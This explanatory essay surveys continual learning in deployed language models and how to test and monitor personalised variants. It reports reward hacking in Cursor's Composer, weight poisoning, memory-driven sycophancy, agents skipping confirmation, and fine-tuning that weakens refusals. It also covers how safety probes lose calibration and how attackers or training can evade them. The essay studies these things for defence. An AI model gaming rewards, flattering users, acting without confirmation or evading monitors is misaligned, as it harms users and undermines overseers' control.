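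Amodei is probably right about the translation agency. Six months of its correspondence might come to a few million tokens, most of it repetitive, and a good set of notes plus a search tool would cover nearly all of it. His argument is weaker for tastes that show only across hundreds of examples. In the earlier comparisons, for example, an adapter did better on product ratings than a few retrieved reviews did.

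### Why unattended training can make a model worse

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that updating a model after release is technically easy, because a developer can keep running its existing training process. The hard part is improving the model automatically. Training runs go wrong and need people to notice and step in, and the same recipe gives models of different quality when the random starting conditions differ. Goedecke expects that a model left to train on its own inputs would probably end up worse than it began.

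One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities in learning new ones. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another. Let g be the gradient of the model's error on a new example, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. Training moves the weights a small step η the other way, by −ηg. If h is the gradient of the error on an old task, the old error changes by about

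−η(h · g).

When h and g point in broadly opposite directions, h · g is negative and the old error rises. Ordinary training limits the damage by mixing many tasks in each step. A model that learns from one person gets a narrow range of examples, perhaps a single correction, with nothing to counteract the change in its weights.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), which Jessy Lin co-wrote before Engram, measured how bad this can be. The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using paraphrases of a single fact for each training step. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

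Their own method reduced the loss to 11% while teaching the model at least as many of the new facts. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. Before each update, they ranked the slots by how heavily the new fact used them and how seldom ordinary text did, then trained only the top 500. Some of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but the method still caused less forgetting than the other two when all three used the same algorithm. It needs a model with such a memory built in, so Engram couldn't simply add it to an existing open model.

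Gwern considers forgetting largely solved by replay, which means mixing some older material into the new training data, and puts the extra cost at perhaps 5%. Larger models also forget less because they have more spare capacity. Lin and colleagues are less optimistic about replay, because the amount of old material grows with experience and modern models go through several stages of training that are hard to reproduce. Both could be right, since the model Lin and colleagues tested has 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But replaying public web text, as Gwern suggests, seems more likely to preserve general knowledge than behavior a developer added later, such as refusing dangerous requests.

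With an adapter, forgetting is at least reversible. If somebody notices the problem, the provider can remove the adapter or restore an earlier copy of it.

Goedecke's other evidence is that programmers expected in 2023 to fine-tune models on their own code, and this mostly didn't work. If fine-tuning fails when people do it deliberately, it seems unlikely to succeed when automated. The cartridge experiments suggest a partial answer to this objection. Training on raw text failed there too, but training on conversations about the text worked, so programmers who trained on raw code may have used the wrong examples. Engram expects a similar change in training data to work, but it has yet to publish evidence from a team's workspace.

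### Which changes need new weights?

Biderman said that deciding what a model should learn and what it should look up is an unsolved problem. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a UC Berkeley-led study published in July 2026, compared eight methods on four kinds of change. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B.

Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, keep the weights fixed and rewrite text. GEPA revises the model's instructions by trial and error, and ACE maintains a written playbook. Most of the others, including self-distillation and GRPO, change the weights. Self-distillation teaches the model new material while keeping its outputs close to its earlier ones, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

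| What changes | Methods that change weights | Methods that rewrite text |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Self-distillation kept all three tasks at or above their starting level | GEPA gained quickly, then lost nearly all of it at the next task |
| Particular facts | GRPO learned some changes without harming other facts | GEPA learned the most changes but harmed other facts |
| Weak trends in noisy data | Self-distillation did well on later years; GRPO got worse | Both got worse on later years |
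| A web app's state, as the agent acts | Fine-tuning helped | The playbook helped |

The second row matters most for a personal assistant. It shows whether each method could learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without getting worse on the unchanged ones. Self-distillation, which was best at accumulating skills, did badly here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

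The study concludes that rewriting prompts is not enough for most kinds of change. Its results are reasonable evidence for updating the weights to learn skills and weak trends, at least in small models. For facts, the test put external storage at a disadvantage because GEPA's instructions apply to every question, so an edit about one fact can disturb the answer to another. A memory feature that stores each fact separately and retrieves only the relevant one should avoid most of this, but the researchers didn't test one. When a client of the agency changes its address, it still seems better to put the new address in a note than in the weights. Biderman, who said that a hotel room number from a year ago belongs on paper, would probably agree.

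The web tasks were the closest to an agent's real work. In Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it, and apply it to an email. On three-step chains like this, a playbook raised the success rate of the larger Qwen-32B from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40%, but its training examples came from stronger models, so this doesn't show that it could have learned the skill from its own attempts.

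### One shared model, retrained often

A company can frequently retrain one model for everybody, a middle option between a frozen model and a private one that never stops learning. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI already trains its current model continuously and releases a version every few months. Cursor releases new versions of its Composer model much more often.

Composer is the best evidence against the idea that frequent training must make a model worse, but people supervise its training closely. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which the training rewarded the wrong behavior. In one, Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command, so these commands never lowered its score. Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

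In the other case, part of the score depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Asking the user a question carried no penalty, so training favored questions over risky edits, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff saw this in their monitoring and changed the scoring.

A personal model could go wrong in the same way. If the agency's assistant got a better score whenever the owner didn't edit its letters, it might learn to write very short letters or to keep asking what she wanted, and she would have no engineers monitoring its behavior.

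She would also have too little data to tell whether most updates had helped. If Composer's 2.28% gain in lasting edits means a rise from 50% to 51.1%, a standard test would need about 31,000 edits from each version to detect it reliably. Cursor can collect that many quickly, but a user making 50 edits a day would need almost two years for each version. She would notice a large change much sooner, and a personal adapter might produce larger changes because it doesn't have to suit anyone else.

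Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. These versions would use less of this data but fit each organization more closely, much like Engram's approach with its teams.

### Poisoned updates

An attacker can influence what a model learns if the model trains on the text it reads. Prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or email changes what a model does, is already a common problem. Goedecke warns of a worse version, "weights injection", in which the text gets into the training data. The attack could then lie dormant until the model gained access to something valuable, such as a payment system, long after the original text had left the context. Goedecke cites research from Anthropic suggesting that a small amount of poisoned data may be enough for such an attack.

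Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a public system that users corrupted. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after people got it to post racist messages. Some had simply told it to repeat their words, so not all of this was learning. But the episode shows how exposed a shared learner is, since anyone could talk to Tay. Because its posts were public, Microsoft found out about the problem within hours, and it had only one system to switch off.

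Poisoning a private model harms fewer people but may be harder to notice. To corrupt the agency's adapter, an attacker would have to get text into the owner's data, perhaps by posing as a client and sending a series of ordinary-looking emails that mention new bank details. Other users wouldn't be affected, so they wouldn't notice the adapter's odd behavior. The owner couldn't find the false details by reading the adapter's weights, as she could by reading a list of notes.

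Gwern speculates that a model trained to be one particular person would resist hostile instructions, much as most people ignore a phishing email. That might protect it from hostile text in its context, but hostile text that gets into the training data changes the person the model is imitating. Training only on what the owner writes or approves would be safer, although hostile text could still get in when she forwards an email without reading it closely. Testing each update, as Cursor does, would catch general damage but could easily miss a change that appears only when a certain client's name comes up.

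### Changing the base model

Goedecke's last objection concerns upgrades. Suppose a model has learned a company's codebase over six months, and then its developer releases a better one. Since an adapter may not work on the new model, the company may have to choose between the better model and the one that has learned its code. Goedecke points to people who refused to give up GPT-4o, and expects users to be even more attached to a model that has learned from them.

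Gwern's solution is for a Guardian Angel to record every message, correction and answer in an append-only log, and for the provider to train each new base model on the whole log. That one training run would replace all the small updates made since the beginning. If it cost $2 per user, a provider with a million users would spend $2 million per upgrade. With two upgrades a year, that is about 33 cents per user per month.

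The log solves most of the problem, but it requires the provider to keep all the private text, and avoiding that was one attraction of storing knowledge in weights. To erase a client's details, the provider must now delete them from the log and retrain the adapter. The new adapter may behave differently from the old one. Her corrected letters are good examples for any model, but her reactions to the old model's drafts are less useful for training a new one. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version of Composer only on reactions to that version's own output, because older data makes training harder.

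Shared models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same base as Composer 2, and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. When Cursor switches, it will have to carry over what Composer has learned from users, but it can do this once and test a single result. A company with a million personal adapters would need a way to check that each new one still suited its user.

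## What safety tests show when users have different variants

The company would also have to check that each new adapter was still safe. Before a release, developers ask a model for help with weapons or malware, try to trick it into complying, and watch how it behaves as an agent. The results describe one set of weights, so if a million users each have their own variant, the results are useful only to the extent that those variants still behave like the tested model.

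### Measuring divergence

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a simple measure of how much behavior changes between version t of a system and the next one:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)].

Here x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives, such as answering, declining or authorizing an action. D is the share of requests on which the two versions give different kinds of outcome. The formula can also compare the tested model with one user's variant. If the translation agency's assistant and the tested model give different kinds of outcome on 20 of 1,000 requests, D is about 2%.

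D is zero if both versions answer every question about a contract, even if only one gets the answers right, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the answers as well. D also counts all changes equally. It is the same whether twenty refusals become answers or ten refusals become answers and ten answers become refusals, and a version that starts agreeing to send money adds as much to D as one that starts refusing to write limericks.

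Chance raises D because a model can respond differently each time. If it refuses a certain request 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so testers have to compare the model with itself first. Comparing each version only with the previous day's also isn't enough, because small changes can add up. If D is 0.5% from each day to the next, divergence from the original after 100 days could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

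### The case for testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers need a different kind of test for systems that learn. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test at release describes the system as it was during the test. Developers apply the result to all users and all later dates because they assume the system will respond to everyone in the same way.
2. A system that learns breaks this assumption, because its behavior depends on its history and each user gives it a different one.
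3. Some of the resulting changes may be harmful, through either ordinary use or deliberate manipulation.
4. Nobody can repeat the full tests after every change to a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

They conclude that tests should cover the paths a system can take as it learns, as well as its starting point.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Pacchiardi and colleagues support the third partly with examples of side effects from ordinary training. In one, rewarding a "nerdy" personality also made a model mention goblins more often. This was harmless, but whoever chose the reward presumably didn't expect it.

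They propose a sandbox in which a system learns from many long, simulated histories in parallel. Testers could script the inputs, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next step. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to run ordinary safety and capability tests. For the agency's assistant, a developer might simulate six months of work for a thousand small businesses and test each copy after each simulated month.

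The sandbox records would also supply training data for a monitor for live systems. Given a system's current state and upcoming inputs, the monitor would predict how the system's behavior will change, how certain that prediction is, and whether someone seems to be steering the system on purpose. The company could then pause learning or restore an earlier state before any harmful behavior appeared.

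Both tools could fail. Two systems that start out almost identical might come to behave very differently, as with long-range weather forecasts. A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior, only some of which appear in the sandbox. A single bad path is enough to show that a danger exists, but testing can't rule one out, however many paths turn out well. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to favor learning methods that make behavior easier to predict, for example by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate. The full sandbox is still a proposal, and nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are in practice.

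### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers can currently make safety training one of the last changes to a model's weights, then test the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post by researchers at the AI safety group Aether, calls this the "last-mover advantage". Developers lose it when a model learns after release, because the model's work for users becomes further training on examples that nobody chose with safety in mind. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk at a 2025 research conference, describes a related problem, that many alignment methods assume a single base model that doesn't change.

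The Aether researchers describe three ways a model's goals could change after release. One is that the job itself rewards bad conduct. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an assistant that learns from what earns approval might develop similar habits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives an example involving refusals. Most users who object to a refusal are legitimate, so a model that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even without an attack.

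A model could also think about a conflict between its goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, decide that one matters more, and store that conclusion for later sessions. Finally, goals could spread between copies of a model that share memories or weight updates.

The effect of bad incentives is the most convincing of these, because Cursor's Composer has already learned to make invalid tool calls when they carried no penalty. The idea that models will revise their own goals is more speculative, and the Aether researchers acknowledge that several others disagree. Spread between copies is mainly a risk for systems that learn together, so in that respect a million private adapters would probably be safer than one model that learns from everyone.

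A developer could regain some of the last-mover advantage by briefly safety-training each updated model before it goes back into use. The Aether researchers are also much less worried about memories in readable text, and think companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents whose weights can change without limit.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that further training on as few as 10 examples could compromise a model's safety behavior, and that even harmless data could weaken it. More recent work has looked at which harmless examples have this effect.

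Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained LoRA adapters on four ordinary kinds of material in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Before training, the rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the four training stages, it averaged 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for Llama.

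The examples that did the most damage had large gradients, meaning that they changed the model's weights the most. Many asked for very short answers, whereas the original model preferred long ones. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples pull a model back toward its behavior before safety training. The agency's owner kept cutting her assistant's emails to five lines, and training a personal adapter on harmless corrections like hers might weaken refusals in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

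Their remedy is to train only on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, after removing those that are unusually easy or hard for the model. This reduced the average success rate of harmful requests to 10.2% for Qwen and 18.3% for Llama. Training on a random 20% gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so most of the improvement for both models came from the choice of examples. The selection takes 51% more computation, and harmful requests still succeeded about five times as often as before training. The method would also be harder to apply to one person's corrections, because it discards four-fifths of the data.

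### How small a change can a test detect?

Even a careful test can miss a change of several percentage points. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tried to measure how small a change a test can reliably find. Kaplan used 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six wordings, and the test also included 35 plainly harmful requests. A separate model classified the replies.

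To measure the noise, Kaplan asked each model every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of this difference came from randomness in the tested models rather than from the model that classified their replies, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier would.

The smallest change in self-interest that the test could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points when Qwen3.5 9B reasoned in text before answering. Without this reasoning, or with Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 6.5 to 11 points on the self-interest and oversight questions. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable change requires four times as many questions, so detecting a 1-point fall in refusals would require more than 4,000 questions.

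Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying how many were subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers looked no different from one trained only on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same model gave the safe response to self-interest questions 30 points less often. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A company that tests its variants only with reasoning on could miss a large change that appears when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

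Llama and Qwen also refused fewer harmful requests after training on correct medical advice. Compared with the original models, the refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen without reasoning. Kaplan calls these unplanned comparisons exploratory, but the results fit with what Bach and colleagues found.

### Three billion tests a day

Suppose a company wants to show that a variant fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests finding no failure is

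(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is about 5%. Passing all 3,000 tests therefore rules out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. That is a modest standard, since a million users who each send 3.6 messages a day could still see a total of 3,600 failures a day.

If each of those users has a variant that changes every day, the company needs 3 billion tests a day, more than 800 times the number of messages its users send. At 800 tokens per reply and 28 cents per million tokens, testing one variant with 3,000 questions costs about 67 cents. Daily testing would cost about $20 a month per user, the price of a typical subscription, not counting the cost of judging the replies. If adapters changed only once a month, testing would cost 67 cents a month per user. These figures assume that the hardware runs at its full rated speed and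 that the questions are independent. In Kaplan's tests, the similarity between different wordings of a question multiplied the variance by up to three.

The company could instead choose 3,000 variants at random and test each one once. If all of them passed, the company could be 95% confident that the average failure rate across all million variants was below 0.1% that day. The tests would cost 67 cents in total and would be a good way to check whether the training method is damaging variants in general.

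A clean result reveals little about any particular variant. If 1,000 of the million variants failed on every request, the average failure rate would be 0.1%, and there would still be a 5% chance of a clean result. The company could run all 3,000 tests on each variant in the sample for about $2,000. If every variant passed, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 of its variants would fail the same tests. But if an attacker had poisoned 100 adapters, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including any of them.

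Testing the variants that have changed most would be more efficient. The Oxford Martin post suggests "drift bounds", under which a system gets a new evaluation once it has moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. This requires a measurement that is easy to run and tracks safety. Kaplan's results show why that is difficult. Training on correct advice moved an internal indicator of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, but the correct advice didn't make the model's behavior more self-interested. An alarm based on that indicator would often go off falsely.

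### Memory already makes frozen models diverge

Keeping the weights frozen doesn't avoid the problem of having too many variants to test. A million people who use a chatbot's memory feature already have a million variants, and the stored notes can change every day. Accepting these variants while objecting to personal adapters because nobody can test them all may be inconsistent, depending on how much memory affects safety.

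Memory can make models more sycophantic, meaning that they put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. With each of three memory systems, models from five families were sycophantic more often, at rates up to 40% higher than when they had the conversation itself in their context. The main cause seemed to be that the memory systems saved the user's mistaken belief but dropped the text that corrected it.

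*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored facts about a user. The median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy cases and on 53% of cases in which an irrelevant memory could affect the answer. The results show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't show how often people encounter it, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

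Other studies found smaller effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic, although memory profiles were associated with more agreement elsewhere in the study. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models gave in more often over ten rounds of pushback. Ordinary personalization did not significantly increase this tendency, but rebuttals that drew heavily on the user's own language and experience did.

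Memory can also affect what a model will do. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories raised the success rate of harmful requests by 15.8% to 243.7%, because models judged the user's intentions more charitably. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents that a user had told to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later carried out high-stakes tasks without checking. If the agency's owner once says "just send it" about an invoice, her assistant might later send a contract without checking with her. On one test of cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more with memory, so better models alone may not solve this.

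Long contexts can cause divergence even when they contain nothing personal. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusal rates changed unpredictably as an agent's context grew longer.

The table compares some of these effects with those of training.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B | Success of harmful requests | Rose from 2.1% to 36.7% |
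| Harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Success of harmful requests | Rose from 3.2% to 44.2% |
| Harmless memories, several models | Success of harmful requests | Rose to between 1.2 and 3.4 times the rate without memory |
| 6,000 harmful medical answers in training, Qwen3.5 9B | Safe answers on self-interest | Fell by 12 points |
| 100 harmful medical answers in the context, Qwen3.5 9B | Safe answers on self-interest | No detectable change |

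Fine-tuning made harmful requests 14 to 17 times as likely to succeed, a much larger increase than memory caused. But these ratios come from different models and tests, and a low starting rate makes a ratio look large. The last two rows are a closer comparison because Kaplan used the same model, questions and reasoning setting for both, but the training set still had 60 times as many examples as the context.

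The objection is partly right, since memory already makes tests at release incomplete. But the evidence so far suggests that changing the weights can weaken refusals more than adding notes does.

Notes are also easier to investigate than changed weights. A memory variant uses the same weights that were tested, so a tester can in principle reproduce its behavior by giving the original model the same text. Once the weights change, there may be no text that would make the original model behave the same way. In practice, though, nobody can try every possible set of notes. The Aether researchers also cite Alex Mallen's point that testers can make up a large store of memories but will find it much harder to imitate months of connected events.

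### Updates with a proven limit

A developer could avoid testing each variant if it could prove in advance that a whole range of weights was safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit and calculating the worst result that any combination of weights within those limits could produce on a set of test examples. The calculation passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers, and takes at most four times as long as an ordinary pass. If later training moves a weight outside its limits, the system moves it back.

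The guarantee holds for any training data, including data from an attacker. With personal adapters, the developer could compute the limits once for the base model and scale down any adapter that exceeded them, using W + sAB with s below 1. A single certificate would then cover all million variants, however often they changed.

The certificate still depends on a sample of test examples. To be 95% confident, the developer must leave a margin of

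√(ln 20 / 2N)

for a failure rate measured on N examples. With 3,000 examples the margin is 2.2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million. That is a lot of examples, but the developer needs them only once, compared with 3 billion tests every day.

So far the method works only on systems much simpler than a chatbot. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on language tasks such as detecting hate speech. For the language tasks, they left the large model unchanged and certified only a single layer that sorted its outputs into categories. In deeper networks, the calculated ranges become too wide to be useful, and the limits may leave the early layers almost no room to change. The developer also has to define failure precisely, which is easy when the model labels comments but much harder when it must avoid helping with anything dangerous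 in a long conversation.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only the weights, and only for requests like those in the test set. Suppose the agency's assistant had a certified adapter and six months of notes. Every request would include the notes, so the certificate would apply only if the developer's test set had included similar notes.

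## Monitoring many variants

Tests and certificates don't cover everything, so a provider also has to monitor variants while people use them. It can monitor the input and output text, the model's internal activity, and the adapter or memory itself.

A classifier that monitors text can work across users whose models have different weights, because it can read a request and the reply without knowing which model wrote the reply. A monitor that reads internal activity depends on the weights that produce it, so one trained on the base model may misread a variant with an adapter. It should work much better across users who share the same weights and differ only in the notes the assistant keeps about them. Because adapters and notes differ from user to user, the provider must inspect each one separately. A reviewer can read notes directly, but can learn little about an adapter without running it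 and comparing it with the base model.

### One text classifier for every variant

Moderation models such as Llama Guard label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that they are easier to reuse across models because they work on text, although they have no access to what happens inside a model before it writes. A provider with a million variants could therefore run a single classifier for all of them, and any improvement to it would protect every user at once.

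The classifier still has to handle different kinds of normal behavior. If the translation agency handles a murder trial, its letters will repeatedly mention weapons and injuries for weeks, and a classifier tuned on ordinary traffic may keep raising alarms.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. A million users who each send 3.6 messages a day would cause about 3,600 false alarms a day. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those, it would also raise 324 correct alarms, so about 8% of all alarms would be correct. At two minutes per alarm, checking all the alarms would take about 16 people working eight-hour days.

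Now suppose 1% of users do work like the murder trial, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their messages. These 10,000 people add 3,600 false alarms a day. The provider then needs 31 reviewers, and only about 4% of alarms are correct. Each of the 10,000 users sets off a false alarm roughly every three days, compared with about once every nine months for each of the other users.

The provider could raise the threshold for everyone, but the classifier would then miss more harmful messages. It could give each user a separate threshold, but someone who causes one false alarm in nine months supplies almost no data for setting it. A higher threshold for people who often write about violence would also help anyone who pretends to be one of them.

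This problem exists with shared weights too, since people use the same model for different work. Personal variants would probably make it worse, because each would adapt to its owner's subjects and style. They would also make unusual behavior harder to detect, because normal behavior would differ between variants. For example, a two-page email is unusual from the agency's assistant, which has learned to write five lines, but normal from the accountant's assistant.

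### Monitoring with shared weights is already imperfect

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models when its staff use them. Automated systems review this activity afterwards, and some classifiers can block it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The evaluation group METR examined that part of the report and published its conclusions in October 2026.

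In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

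The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

Anthropic had also overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The disclosure affected Anthropic's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic serves most customers from shared weights, so failures like this can happen without a million variants. But a gap affecting only a few hundred variants would presumably be even easier to overlook.

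### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. If x is such a list, a typical probe computes a score

s = w · x + b

and raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold T. Here w is a list of 4,096 numbers and b is a single number, and a developer can learn both from a few hundred labeled examples. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed x. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite research that informed the misuse probes in public versions of Google's Gemini.

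An adapter changes x but leaves w, b and T the same. A provider could easily store a separate probe for each user, since a probe's 4,096 numbers take up about 8 KB, compared with roughly a gigabyte for some adapters. Checking that a million probes all worked would be much harder.

Researchers have therefore tested whether a probe trained on one model works on models derived from it. They usually report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

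In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). Duan tested rank-16 LoRA adapters and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. Shire and Kim tested 16 updates to public models.

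| Change to the model | Effect on the unchanged probe |
|---|---|
| Chat training (Tsatsos) | AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Distillation (Tsatsos) | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Public model updates (Shire and Kim) | AUC changed by at most 0.0058 |
| Quantization (Duan) | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases |
| LoRA (Duan) | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases |
| LoRA on a quantized model (Duan) | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases |

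Duan's results are the most relevant to personal adapters and the least encouraging. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests the model should refuse.

Tsatsos found that distillation and chat training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes still worked, perhaps because much of the movement was orthogonal to their weight vector w and so didn't affect their scores. Other changes to a model could easily shift its activations along w instead.

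Some of the disagreement may come from where the probes read the activity. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes moved between base models and their trained successors with little loss when they read the activity at the words of a text, but transferred only partially when they read it at the position where the model forms its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan read only the last token of a chat-format prompt, just before the answer. Position can't explain all of the disagreement, because Duan found similar or larger drops with probes that read the response. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan included six fixed layers, some of which may have been poor choices.

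Results are also mixed for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can try to interpret. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, found that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. With Gemma 2B, the autoencoder trained on the base version reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that base features remained relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns. An analyst who had learned what a feature meant in the base model could therefore misread it in a variant.

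### A good ranking can hide a bad alarm rate

A probe can become useless as an alarm even if its AUC barely changes. AUC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now exceed the alarm threshold.

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. After the update, that share at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If scores follow a bell curve, a 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts, and shifting the scores up by 1.3 standard deviations raises the rate to about 15%.

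If a million users send 3.6 million messages a day, a rise of that size in every variant would increase daily false alarms from about 36,000 to 544,000, which the provider would notice. A fall in the alarm rate could be more dangerous, because the probe would let more through and nobody would have a reason to complain.

The provider can correct the rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This worked in all nine cases in the first phase of Shire and Kim's experiments. It is also cheap because the model only has to read the prompts. At the full rated speed of the hardware used in the earlier examples, reading 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would cost about 0.8 cents per variant, or $8,000 for a million variants.

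But stored prompts may not resemble what a particular user writes. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a new threshold restored the intended rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones. A threshold set on general questions could therefore be wrong for someone who mostly translates murder trials.

When the ranking itself has deteriorated, a developer can try realignment, which runs the same unlabeled text through the base model and the variant and learns a mapping between their internal activity. In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that one form of realignment left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13. A provider would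 probably have to reset the threshold after realigning the probe.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabeled text to move probes between models in 30 pairs. The simplest probes transferred best and did better than chance on core tasks, though that is a low standard for a safety system. This method could help a provider that replaces its base model and has to rebuild its monitors.

Attackers can interfere with these repairs. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored harmless prompts with harmful ones, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. In another experiment, the attacker controlled the update and knew how the probe worked. For one of three targeted kinds of harm, detection fell in three of five runs. Neither of the two automatic checks revealed the drop, but a test on labeled harmful prompts did, so a provider should keep some of those prompts for checking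 its variants.

Ordinary training could have a similar effect if it rewards a model for avoiding alarms. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which deliberately uses probe scores in training, warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behavior continues. Suppose a provider blocks any reply that sets off a probe, and a personal adapter learns from the replies its owner approves. The owner can approve only replies that aren't blocked, so the adapter might gradually learn to produce activity that the probe doesn't recognize.

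### Auditing an adapter

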